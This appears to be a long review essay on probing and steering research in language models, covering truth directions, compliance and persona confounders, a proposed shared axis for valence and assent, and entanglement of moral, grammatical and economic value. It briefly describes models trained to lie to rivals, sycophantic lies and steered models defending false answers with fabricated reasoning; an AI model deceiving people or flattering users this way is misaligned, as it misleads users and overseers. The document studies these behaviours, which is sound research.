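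These scores don't fully carry over to other models. In Gemma 3 27B, the plain-text truth probe again scored well on likelihood (0.956) and failed on compliance (0.050). In Gemma 4 31B, it scored close to chance on both likelihood (0.592) and compliance (0.514), and 0.001 on persona belief. The same statements and method produced a direction that tracked compliance with instructions in two models and the persona's belief in the third.

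### What decorrelated training data changed

Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe uses the same kind of true and false statements in chat format, but adds "forced-opposite" questions. For example, the prompt might tell the model always to answer "No" and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supplied both answers and labelled each by whether it was factually correct. The models gave more than 99 per cent of the probability to the false answer that followed the instruction, so the true answer in these examples was both unlikely and contrary to the instruction.

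The new probe scored 1.000 on compliance, up from 0.105, and 0.976 with the same persona prompt, up from 0.885. It also covers a third topic, chemical symbols, but a version without that topic did equally well, so the forced-opposite questions probably account for the improvement.

The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising because the researchers designed the training data to remove those two confounders. The other results are more informative. No training example described a persona's private belief, yet the score on the private-belief test rose from 0.791 to 1.000. Replies under persona prompts also differ greatly from one-word answers about chemical symbols, yet the new probe's average on those replies was at least 0.900 in all three models. It did worse for some fictional personas, with a low of 0.693 for a wizard in Gemma 3.

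Removing known confounders may leave others. In Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 when true and false replies followed the same persona prompt. Some other property must have distorted its score, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

### Two targets that always agree

The forced-opposite questions worked because they contain cases where the true answer and the obedient answer differ. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses a simple game to show why such cases are necessary. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

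With allies, the true value and the answer the game prescribes are always the same. Someone who fits a probe for truth to these trials and someone who fits a probe for the prescribed answer will enter identical activations and identical labels, and will get the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so for this one probe

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

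Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it gave every rival the wrong value. At the final layer, the probe fitted to ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The model still represented the true value, since a probe fitted to both ally and rival trials recovered it perfectly from the same activations.

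A probe trained on data where the true and prescribed answers always agree will not always follow the prescribed answer when they differ. In two other models, which gave rivals the same value whatever the secret was, probes fitted to ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Testing on more data of the same kind doesn't show which answer a probe will follow. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were both perfect on new ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 for truth on the same rival trials.

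If two properties agree on every training example, no amount of such data can show which one a probe detects. Only examples on which they disagree can show that. This is true because of the labels, whatever the size of the model or the type of probe, so it applies well beyond this game. For example, if every typical act in a dataset is good and every atypical act is bad, adding a million similar sentences will not show whether a probe has found typicality or goodness.

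The probe fitted to both kinds of trial had about twice as much training data, so disagreement between the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. There is evidence against this from a variant where the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. In that variant, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect in deeper layers. Although the probe could read the value, steering the trained Gemma model along this direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

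The same rule explains why Marks and Tegmark could not separate truth from common belief, since nearly everyone who knows the subject agrees on which country a city is in. Historical errors can separate the two because they are false but people once believed them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted a probe to distinguish falsehoods that people of an era believed from falsehoods they did not, and found that its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because unrelated vectors in a space this large are also nearly perpendicular.

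### How general a truth direction is

If probes fitted to different material find different directions, a model might have many narrow representations of truth instead of a general one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and narrow representations. They compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical (where a "true" statement describes conduct that people generally approve of). Probes fitted to any one of these worked well on the others.

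These probes failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contains sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers count a true statement as a lie because it violates the user's expectation. A single probe fitted to all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude from this that a general direction exists even though the narrower probes miss it.

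This conclusion may be too strong. Suppose true and false statements differ only along the first axis in one domain and only along the second in another. The direction (1, 1) then classifies statements in both domains, even though the model has no general representation of truth. Ying and colleagues raise the possibility that the general direction is a sum of narrower ones. Their labels are also a problem. A probe that succeeds on both ordinary facts and the "pretend" dataset has to rank true statements higher in the first and false statements higher in the second, so it cannot be a probe for literal truth. Von Klinski and colleagues instead counted a false statement as false even when it followed instructions. Both definitions are reasonable, but they require different directions.

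Ying and colleagues used a measure they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity to predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer (R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). The measure is the correlation between two probes' projections over the test data. If one probe classifies a dataset almost perfectly and another gives nearly the same scores, the second will also classify well. But a high value does not show that the two directions coincide inside the model, since it reached 0.95 in the earlier two-cluster example for directions 72 degrees apart.

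There is better evidence for directions that work in only one domain. Ying and colleagues repeatedly fitted a probe to all domains and removed its direction from the activations, then did the same for smaller groups of domains. The directions that remained were still accurate within their own domain but close to chance in the others. The narrower directions also worked better for steering. On 1,024 factual questions put to a smaller Llama model, steering with them raised the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by about 5 per cent on average, while steering with the general direction, which classifies the widest range of material, lowered it by about 7 per cent. Both effects are small, and the questions were all factual, which suits directions fitted to facts.

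A truth direction also responds to the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed supporting or contradicting premises before a hypothesis. For example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere counts against the hypothesis that its shortest days are in June. The probes' truth estimates generally rose after supporting premises and fell after contradicting ones, as one would want if they track truth and not just how familiar a sentence is.

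But the probes' estimates also changed when they should not have. In Llama-2-7B, when probes were fitted to hypotheses without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often changed the estimate about as much as a relevant premise did. Fitting the probes to examples with premises reduced this error but did not eliminate it. Later turns in a conversation can have a similar effect. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truthfulness probe to the first turn of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and left it unchanged afterwards. The probe's readings then moved with whichever answer the model kept. These results, along with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found on "opposite day", make it risky to treat a projection as a fixed measure of what the model represents as true.

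Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the direction causally affects these judgements. In Llama-2-13B, they moved the activations for a premise toward "false" and measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Hypotheses that followed from the premise became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that contradicted it became more probable. The model seems to use a premise's position along the truth direction when it evaluates later statements, even though irrelevant text can also shift that position.

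## A shared axis for good and true

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) proposes that language models use a single direction, the Valence-Assent Axis, to represent both how good something is and whether the model assents to a claim. This resembles the "common currency" theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain compares different rewards by converting them to one scale. If the proposal is correct, pushing a model toward favourable judgements would also push it toward accepting false statements.

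### Building the axis

Lu and colleagues wrote prompts around 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct either answer A for support or B for oppose, or rate its support from 0 to 9. To find the axis, they took 134 of the statements, on which the model's answers split about evenly, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They then computed the first principal component, the direction along which these activations vary most. At layer 28 of 48, this component explained 26.3 per cent of the variance. Projections onto it had a correlation of 0.892 with how strongly the model leaned toward support, while no other component's correlation exceeded 0.3 in absolute value.

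They chose layer 28 because the directions from the two versions of the task were most similar there. The correlation between the two vectors, which nearly equals their cosine, was 0.761. The axis therefore represents more than the letter A, which is never the answer in the rating version.

The method finds this axis without good or bad labels, but it still favours the model's answer over the statement's topic. The prompts differ only in the statement, so the activations at the last token can differ only in what the statement is about and what the model is about to answer. The statements cover 30 topics, which spread the variation in subject over many directions. The answer has only two values, so the largest component unsurprisingly separates them.

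Supporting a value statement is also different from finding its topic good. For example, people who support "Unpaid internships should be banned", a statement from a later task, usually think unpaid internships are bad. Support here means assent to a claim about what ought to happen. The axis is therefore an assent axis from the start, and the argument that it also carries valence depends on how it transfers to other tasks.

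### Headlines, words and letters

The main transfer test used 175 news headlines, which the model had to either label as positive (M) or negative (N) or rate from 0 to 9. Lu and colleagues steered along the axis at 11 strengths, scaled to run from α = −1 to α = 1. Answers became more positive as α rose, with coefficients of 0.734 for the letters and 0.839 for the ratings. These are presumably standardised, since the slope for answers scored from 0 to 1 could be at most about 0.68 per unit of α. The effect appeared in all eight models tested, five from the Qwen2.5 family and one each from Llama, Mistral and Gemma, with coefficients between 0.537 and 0.913.

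Next, the model chose between two words with almost no context. Steering strongly shifted its choice in 80 pairs that contrast a positive word with a negative one (0.795), but not in 20 neutral pairs such as "banana" and "apple" (0.03, not significant). Lu and colleagues also had the model classify words as "Positive" or "Negative" and computed a valence axis from those activations. The words' projections onto this axis and the original one correlated at 0.964.

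For truth, they used 100 statements about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", which the model had to call "right" or "wrong". Projections on the resulting truth axis correlated at 0.995 with projections on the original axis. With 1,000 sums, half of them wrong, the correlation was 0.988.

Two directions can be far apart and still produce correlated projections, as the two-cluster example in the opening section showed. Lu and colleagues also published the correlations between the vectors themselves, which are much lower.

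| Model | Word valence: projections | Word valence: vectors | Alphabet truth: projections | Alphabet truth: vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
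| Mistral 7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |

In the 14B model, the original axis is about 56 degrees from the valence axis and 50 degrees from the truth axis. Lu and colleagues describe the truth axis as "almost perfectly aligned", which is true of the projections but not of the directions. Still, a cosine similarity of 0.5 is far above chance for vectors with thousands of entries. Even the two versions of the value task reached only 0.761, so a value close to 1 would be unlikely here. The axes most likely share a substantial component, and each also has a part specific to its task.

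### Arguments that follow the verdict

Lu and colleagues then tested whether steering changes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. They required the model to write out its reasoning before judging the alphabetical order of 30 word pairs and answering 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. To combine true and false items, they reversed the sign of α for the false ones. They call the resulting value alignment pressure. It is positive when steering pushes the model toward the right answer and negative when it pushes the model toward the wrong one.

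In the 14B model, each unit of alignment pressure raised the log odds of a correct answer by 6.77 for alphabetical order and 6.01 for the factual questions. Without steering, the model got 95 per cent of the alphabetical items right, a log odds of 2.94. If the fitted slope holds across the whole range, full pressure toward the wrong answer would lower this to 2.94 − 6.77 = −3.83, or an accuracy of about 2 per cent.

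Steering also made the reasoning worse. Lu and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek R1, sort the responses by whether the reasoning was factually correct and whether it supported the answer. They call false reasoning that supports the answer a coherent hallucination, and correct reasoning followed by the opposite answer contradictory reasoning. Each unit of steering toward the wrong answer multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination, relative to sound reasoning, by about 11 for alphabetical order and about 19 for the factual questions. The odds of contradictory reasoning rose nearly as steeply, by factors of 8 and 15, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Steering therefore led the model to support some answers with false reasoning, but in other cases it changed the answer and left the reasoning correct.

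The best-known example concerns the false statement that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order. In the published transcripts, the 32B model, when steered toward "right", defends the statement by claiming that "i" comes before "h", but the 7B model makes the same mistake without steering. At the strongest steering setting, the 14B model correctly writes that "h" comes before "i" but still answers "right".

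A clearer example is the question of whether more than 20 per cent of Americans have passports. Without steering, Mistral 7B put the share at about 16 per cent and answered "No". With slight positive steering, it put the share at 65 per cent and answered "Yes", so the stated figure changed along with the answer. With slight negative steering, the 14B model wrote that 43 per cent of adults had passports and that this was well above 20 per cent, but answered "No".

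Coherent hallucinations on the factual questions increased with pressure in all eight models, and larger models were no less affected. The alphabetical results cover only Qwen models, because four models scored below the 80 per cent accuracy that Lu and colleagues required.

In the last experiment, which was open-ended, the 14B model had to "critically evaluate" 30 debatable statements and end with a one-sentence conclusion. Steering upward moved both the reasoning and the conclusion toward supporting the statements, but it affected the conclusion more (0.785) than the reasoning (0.467). For example, under the strongest positive steering, the model still attributed the claim that the number 8 brings wealth to superstition rather than evidence, yet concluded that the number "indeed brings wealth and prosperity".

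The share of sound reasoning was 66.7 per cent at α = −1 and 36.7 per cent at α = 1. The choice of statements could explain much of this gap. Eight of the 30 statements are conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as the flat-earth theory, and it is harder to argue soundly for them than against them.

A direction can have these effects on reasoning without representing goodness. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) fitted directions to the answer the model would later give. They recorded activations in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models just before the reasoning began, then took the difference between the mean activations for cases where the model went on to answer yes and cases where it answered no. They randomised which option was A and which was B so that the direction could not simply represent a letter. The directions predicted the final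 answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but were less accurate on logical deduction, where the models needed the reasoning to work out the answer.

Steering along these directions produced the same kinds of failure. One model defended a sentence about Lionel Messi as plausible by asserting that he was a basketball player. Other responses drew conclusions that did not follow from their correct premises. Steering with random perpendicular vectors of the same length changed fewer answers. Lu and colleagues did not run this comparison. Cox and colleagues tested only one model trained specifically to reason before answering, and steering had little success on it, so the effect may be weaker in such models. Cox and colleagues also point out that they steered while the model was writing its final answer, so part of the effect may be a direct push on that answer. The contradictory responses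 in Lu and colleagues' experiments also suggest such a push.

### Goodness, truth or the coming answer

The axis may therefore encode the answer the model is about to give, and not goodness or truth. A simple formula shows why most of the transfer tests cannot rule this out. Suppose the projection of a prompt on the axis is

p = gG + tT + yY

where G is 1 for something good and −1 for something bad, T is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and Y is 1 if the model is about to give an affirmative answer and −1 if not. The numbers g, t and y are how much of each property the axis carries.

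Letters of the alphabet are neither good nor bad, so G is 0 in the alphabet task. If the model answers accurately, it affirms exactly the true statements, so Y = T and p = (t + y)T. In the word task, T is 0 and the model answers "Positive" for exactly the good words, so p = (g + y)G. A shared axis for goodness and truth, with large g and t, would separate the items in both tasks, but so would an axis that represents only the affirmative answer, with g = t = 0. A study of typicality that asked "Is this typical?" and "Is this good?" would have the same problem, because an axis for "yes" would appear in both sets of activations.

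Some of Lu and colleagues' controls narrow down what the axis could represent. It cannot represent one particular token, because the favourable answer was A in one task, M in another, a high number in the rating tasks, "right" for the alphabet and a full sentence in the open-ended evaluations. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues steered along truth directions without restricting the output, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", which suggests that the effect is not tied to English words. But Lu and colleagues always used A for support and M for positive, and they never asked whether a headline was negative or a statement false.

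The test in which the model chooses between two words is the best evidence that the axis carries some valence, because neither "happy" nor "sad" affirms anything. Lu and colleagues also presented each pair in both orders, and the null result for neutral pairs shows that steering did not simply favour one position. However, 20 of the 80 valenced pairs are about knowledge, such as "correct" and "incorrect" or "true" and "false", and the pairs meant to capture feelings include "support" and "oppose", the two answers that defined the axis. The reported slope pools all 80 pairs, but it is too large and precise to come only from these words, so steering probably does favour words like "happy". Separate slopes for each group would show how much.

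"Valence" may be the wrong name for a shared axis. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) argues that current tests for pleasant or unpleasant states in models do not distinguish those states from value judgements or from the model attributing such states to something else. Classifying "loss" as a negative word, for example, is a value judgement, and a model could make it without being in an unpleasant state.

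A model's mistakes can help show whether the axis tracks the truth or the model's coming answer, because the two differ when the model is wrong. Lu and colleagues used scores on the axis to predict both the true answers and the model's own answers in the alphabet task. Gemma 2 9B was right only 51 per cent of the time, and the scores predicted its own answers perfectly (an AUROC of 1.000) but the truth much less well (0.706). The 14B model was right 92 per cent of the time, so its results (1.000 for its own answers and 0.990 for the truth) provide little evidence. In seven of the eight models, the scores predicted the model's own answers better than the truth. The exception was the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, where the scores predicted the truth almost perfectly (0.999) and the model's own answers slightly less well (0.938), although only 78 per cent of those answers were correct. This result deserves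 a follow-up because an axis that carried only the coming answer would not produce it.

Other work shows that models have components for affirmative answers in general. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a neuron whose output weights most strongly promote "true" and "yes" and most strongly suppress "false". These weights alone do not show what the neuron does in a given prompt, but they show how a model could promote "true" and "yes" together without representing goodness. Asking for an answer also affects truth directions. The shift that Poulis and colleagues found after adding "Is the following correct?" largely disappeared when the prompt did not end with the word "Answer".

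### Axes built without verdicts

Two studies avoid this problem by starting from data in which the model isn't asked for a verdict. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. They used conversations in which an assistant tries to rewrite a paragraph to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. To find the direction, they took a paragraph written after the assistant had discovered the criterion and subtracted the average activation before the text met the criterion from the average activation afterward.

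They then ran the control that Lu and colleagues lacked. After Qwen3-8B had attempted problems from a mathematics competition, they asked it whether its answer was correct. Projections on the axis were higher for "yes" than for "no", and steering upward produced more "yes" answers. When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, both effects reversed. If the axis represented affirmation, steering upward would have produced more "yes" answers to both questions, so it must represent something closer to expected success.

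The axis also links success to preference. After Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", the word's projection on the axis increased. Instructing the models to use the word when naming variables made them write code with fewer comments, as steering toward high value had done. These results partly support the common-currency idea, but the axis does not seem to measure how desirable things are. The projection did not rise in the same way when the word appeared in the user's message, and steering at that position did not make the model choose the word more often.

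In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted a "preference vector" to choices between pairs of tasks. The fitting data included no truth judgements, yet the vector separated true statements from false ones by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma-3-27B and 1.27 in Qwen-3.5-122B. If the scores are normally distributed, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82. This separation is hard to explain by an upcoming "yes" in the model's output, so it is better evidence than the alphabet result for a link between truth and model preferences.

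A simpler explanation than a shared representation of goodness and truth is that an assistant trained to be honest would prefer saying true things, just as it prefers harmless tasks. This would fit the experiment, because Gilg and colleagues presented the statements either as something the user asked the model to say or as an answer the model had already given. The vector also seems to track whatever the current persona favours. It scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than benign ones under the normal assistant persona but 1.15 points higher under an evil persona, so it does not track moral goodness as such.

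There is also evidence against Lu and colleagues' claim that opinions and facts share one axis. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found that a small set of attention heads carries a signal that a statement is wrong, both when a model judges isolated facts and when a user presses it to agree with a false belief. Agreement on matters of opinion used the same heads, but their output pointed in a perpendicular direction. This doesn't refute the claim, because agreeing with a user's opinion is different from stating one's own.

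A single axis also doesn't have to carry all the valence in a model. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) derived a valence direction for Qwen3-4B from nine stories. After the researchers removed this direction, a new probe could still read the sentiment of film reviews (an AUROC of 0.907, down from 0.909). A model could therefore represent most valence separately from assent, even if the Valence-Assent Axis carries some of it.

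### Bad truths and good falsehoods

Separating assent from goodness requires true statements that describe something bad and false statements that would be good if true. It also requires some questions about false statements to which the correct answer is "yes". The next table shows how projections should differ depending on what the axis represents.

| Statement | Question | Goodness | Truth | Affirmative answer |
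|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking kills millions of people a year (true, bad) | Is this true? | Low | High | High |
| Smoking kills millions of people a year (true, bad) | Is this false? | Low | High | Low |
| No child has ever died of hunger (false, good) | Is this true? | High | Low | Low |
| No child has ever died of hunger (false, good) | Is this false? | High | Low | High |

With only these two kinds of statement, goodness and truth would be exact opposites, so the full design also needs good truths and bad falsehoods. If all the combinations are equally common and the model answers correctly, G, T and Y are uncorrelated, and a regression can estimate g, t and y separately. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used similarly crossed material, pairing immoral scenarios with pleasant details and moral ones with unpleasant details.

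*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that when a question was reversed with "not", as in "Do you not agree?", some models used "yes" to mean "I agree" and others used it to mean "I do not agree". Reversing the question by replacing "true" with "false", or "support" with "oppose", avoids this ambiguity.

Reversing the question is still not enough to show whether the axis represents the word "yes", an affirmative verdict or both. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten models moral dilemmas while independently varying the question, the order of the options and their labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.70 against the word "yes" but almost none for or against affirmative verdicts (0.04). GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias for or against the word (−0.03) but a bias of 0.42 toward affirmative verdicts, whatever their label.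 An axis could likewise reflect either bias or both. Telling them apart would require the label "A" to mean "true" in half the prompts and "false" in the other half.

Response format can also affect the judgement itself. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, an earlier study by Lu, Wang and a third co-author, compared binary choices with continuous ratings and found a consistent negative bias in models' judgements of values and sentiment. A crossed experiment should therefore include both formats.

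Steering would test causally whether the axis represents valence or affirmation. Researchers could derive the axis from the original value statements, then steer the model upward along it while asking whether a headline is positive and, separately, whether it is negative. If the axis represents valence, the model should say "yes" more often to the first question and less often to the second. If it represents affirmation, the model should say "yes" more often to both.

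## Moral, grammatical and economic value confused

A kind act, a well-formed sentence and an expensive watch are good in different senses, which people rarely confuse. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya tested whether language models also distinguish these senses. They used crossed material, which Lu and colleagues' tests lacked, and examined behaviour, geometry and causal effect in some of the same models. This makes the study the closest thing to a template for comparing typicality and goodness.

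### Seventeen actions in 68 versions

The researchers started with 17 first-person sentences about different actions, seven of them morally good, three neutral and seven bad. The actions range from "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" to planning an attack on a crowd. The researchers wrote each sentence in four versions, from no grammatical errors to four or more, which gave them a first set of 68 sentences. The least grammatical version of the kidney sentence is "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes."

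For the second set, they kept the grammar correct and added an object irrelevant to the act. In one version of the kidney sentence, the nurse wears a $25 Casio watch, and in another a $39,500 Patek Philippe. Every action appears at all four levels of error and all four levels of price, so the morality of a sentence doesn't predict its level of error or price.

Two groups of 67 people rated the first set from −10 to 10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. The ratings had a correlation of 0.05, so the morality of what a sentence described had almost no effect on how grammatical people found it. The moral ratings also had a correlation of 0.05 with the retail prices in the second set, but this is a weaker baseline because nobody asked people to judge the prices, and they might value a watch less when it appears beside a crime.

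The error counts are approximate. The researchers count one error in "I sell counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients", but the sentence is grammatically correct, and people rated it slightly higher than the version with no errors (8.56 against 8.21). This matters little because the main comparisons use people's ratings instead of the counts.

### Ratings that follow the wrong property

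Each model rated ten sentences at a time on a single scale, and the researchers repeated this 100 times with different selections. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical ratings correlated at 0.46. The model gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.77 for grammar, although the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water for villages. That sentence contains one of the errors the researchers added, "saving" for "savings", although *Value Entanglement* calls both sentences perfectly grammatical. People ranked the two sentences in the opposite order, rating them 8.22 and 4.95.

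The next table shows how models' grammar ratings correlate with people's moral and grammatical ratings. It also shows how the models' price ratings correlate with their own moral ratings and with the logarithm of the real price. If the models did not entangle these kinds of value, both "morality" columns would be close to zero.

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and grammar | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and real price |
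|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.07 | 0.96 | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
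| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The grammar effect is absent or tiny in recent closed models, whose weights are not public. GPT-3.5 is also closed but has the highest figure in the table, although the researchers describe the effect as absent from closed models in general. The number of parameters doesn't explain the differences either, as its correlation with the size of the effect is only 0.03. Models from the same family tend to show similar effects, which suggests that how developers train them matters more.

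The price effect is more persistent. It remains in the small closed models GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and in many open models, including the very large Qwen3 235B. But it has disappeared from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it is not a general property of language models.

The wording of the prompt may explain some of the price effect. The researchers prompted models to "rate the sentence" by the value of the object in it, on a scale from near $0 to over $1 million. A $25 watch and a $450 watch are almost indistinguishable on that scale, and a model could easily interpret "rate the sentence" as a request to rate the whole scene. When the researchers defined economic value as a market price with no moral or emotional connotations, its correlation with morality stayed significant in only 5 of the 19 models that had shown it. In Qwen2.5 72B, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.13.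 Defining grammaticality helped less, leaving significant correlations in 6 of 11 models.

Asking models to reason step by step before answering worked best. It removed the grammar effect from all 11 models and the price effect from 15 of the 19. These models can therefore separate the kinds of value, even if they don't do so when they answer immediately.

Giving models examples of correct ratings often increased the confusion. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and grammatical ratings rose from 0.48 in the comparison run to 0.72 with examples. The choice of examples may be partly responsible, since both grammatical ones had pleasant content (children playing happily and a girl finishing her homework). That can't be the whole explanation, because neutral examples of prices, such as a laptop and a postage stamp, raised GPT-5.4 nano's price effect from 0.46 to 0.83.

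Moral value affects the models' grammar and economic ratings, but grammar and price have almost no effect on their moral ratings. Models' moral ratings had correlations of at least 0.91 with people's moral ratings and at most 0.09 with people's grammar ratings. Price had no detectable effect on moral ratings, which is unsurprising because a nurse's watch is a background detail with no bearing on the ethics of giving away a kidney. The grammar result is better evidence of a real asymmetry, because four errors in a short sentence are hard to miss.

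### What the projections show

The researchers used a difference of means to fit a direction in the models' activations for each kind of value. They fitted these directions on a separate set of sentences, including 48 about good acts and 48 about bad ones for the moral direction. One good act is smuggling clean water into a war-torn city every night, and one bad act is detonating a nuclear device in the Mariana Trench to cause a tsunami. Several of the other bad acts are also far-fetched, such as releasing a swarm of nanobots. The moral direction may therefore partly reflect how plausible an act is as well as how moral it is, which would matter a great deal in a study of typicality.

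Projections on the moral direction tracked people's ratings of 464 other moral scenarios. None of the three directions tracked unrelated properties, such as the size of animals or the temperature of US states, so they represent something more specific than magnitude in general.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the sentences' projections on the moral and grammatical directions peaked at 0.75, at layer 21. A sentence's morality and its errors both affected its grammatical projection, but errors had no significant effect on its moral projection. *Value Entanglement* concludes that the directions themselves are very close together, but correlated projections cannot establish this, as the two-cluster example in the opening section showed. The paper reports no angle between the moral and grammatical directions in any of the chat models.

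The researchers report a correlation of 0.58 between the moral and grammatical directions of an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector. The correlation between either direction and one for physical movement was 0.04. But they built the first two directions from phrases such as "ethical" and "well written", minus their opposites, so both contrast praise with criticism. This could account for much of the correlation between them.

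The asymmetry does not require the model to treat morality differently from other kinds of value. Let the first axis be moral content and the second grammatical form, and suppose that the sentences have a standard deviation of 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Let the moral direction be v = (0.99, 0.15) and the grammatical direction w = (0.15, 0.99). They lean toward each other equally, with a cosine of 0.30, but

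share of variance along w that comes from morality = (0.15 × 3)² / ((0.15 × 3)² + 0.99²) ≈ 17%

share of variance along v that comes from grammar = 0.15² / ((0.99 × 3)² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.3%

Morality noticeably distorts the grammatical readout, while grammar barely affects the moral one. This may be only because the sentences vary more in moral content than in grammaticality. The researchers suggest instead that it is because developers emphasise moral judgement more in training. Comparing how far the activations spread along each axis would help decide between the two explanations.

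The asymmetry is also less clear inside the models than in their ratings. In the last layers of Mistral Small 24B, grammatical errors clearly affected the moral projection too. For two of the three models, the appendix also has conflicting results for the same layers. The effect of errors on the grammatical projection is reported as an F statistic, which is around 1 when errors make no difference. For layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, it is 46.05 in one table and 0.68 in another. If the lower figure is right, the grammatical direction did not detect errors in these sentences at that layer, and its correlation with the moral direction is weak evidence about grammar. The two tables agree better for Qwen2.5 7B, where both show that errors and morality each had an effect.

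The correlation between moral and economic projections changed sign across layers. It was positive in early layers, peaking at 0.37 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.25 in Gemma-2 9B and 0.33 in Mistral Small, and negative in the middle layers, at −0.80, −0.47 and −0.56 respectively. Sentences about good acts therefore scored lower on economic value in the middle layers, yet all three models gave the objects in those sentences higher price ratings in their answers. Either later layers reverse the relation again or the answer depends on something other than this direction. At least in these layers, one cannot infer the sign of a behavioural effect from the sign of the correlation.

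The result also depends on the items used to fit the economic direction. The researchers fitted a second version after replacing branded items with generic ones, such as a Banksy painting with a "famous painting". At layer 36 of Gemma-2 9B, the correlation between moral and economic projections was 0.15 with the original direction and 0.95 with the generic one. The cosine between the two economic directions at that layer was only 0.18, although they are supposed to represent the same property.

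To find out when entanglement arises, the researchers compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions, which are trained only to predict text. Both had correlated projections, so instruction tuning cannot be the only cause. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable. In Mistral Small, however, their correlations differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price. Because correlations range from −1 to 1, differences this large mean the two versions' correlations had opposite signs. The effect of instruction tuning on entanglement may therefore depend on the model.

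### Removal and reversal

The causal experiment changed the moral component of the activations while models rated grammar and price. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings also moved closer to human ratings. Results were similar in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as animal size, did not change. The moral direction therefore seems to have some causal influence on judgements of other kinds of value.

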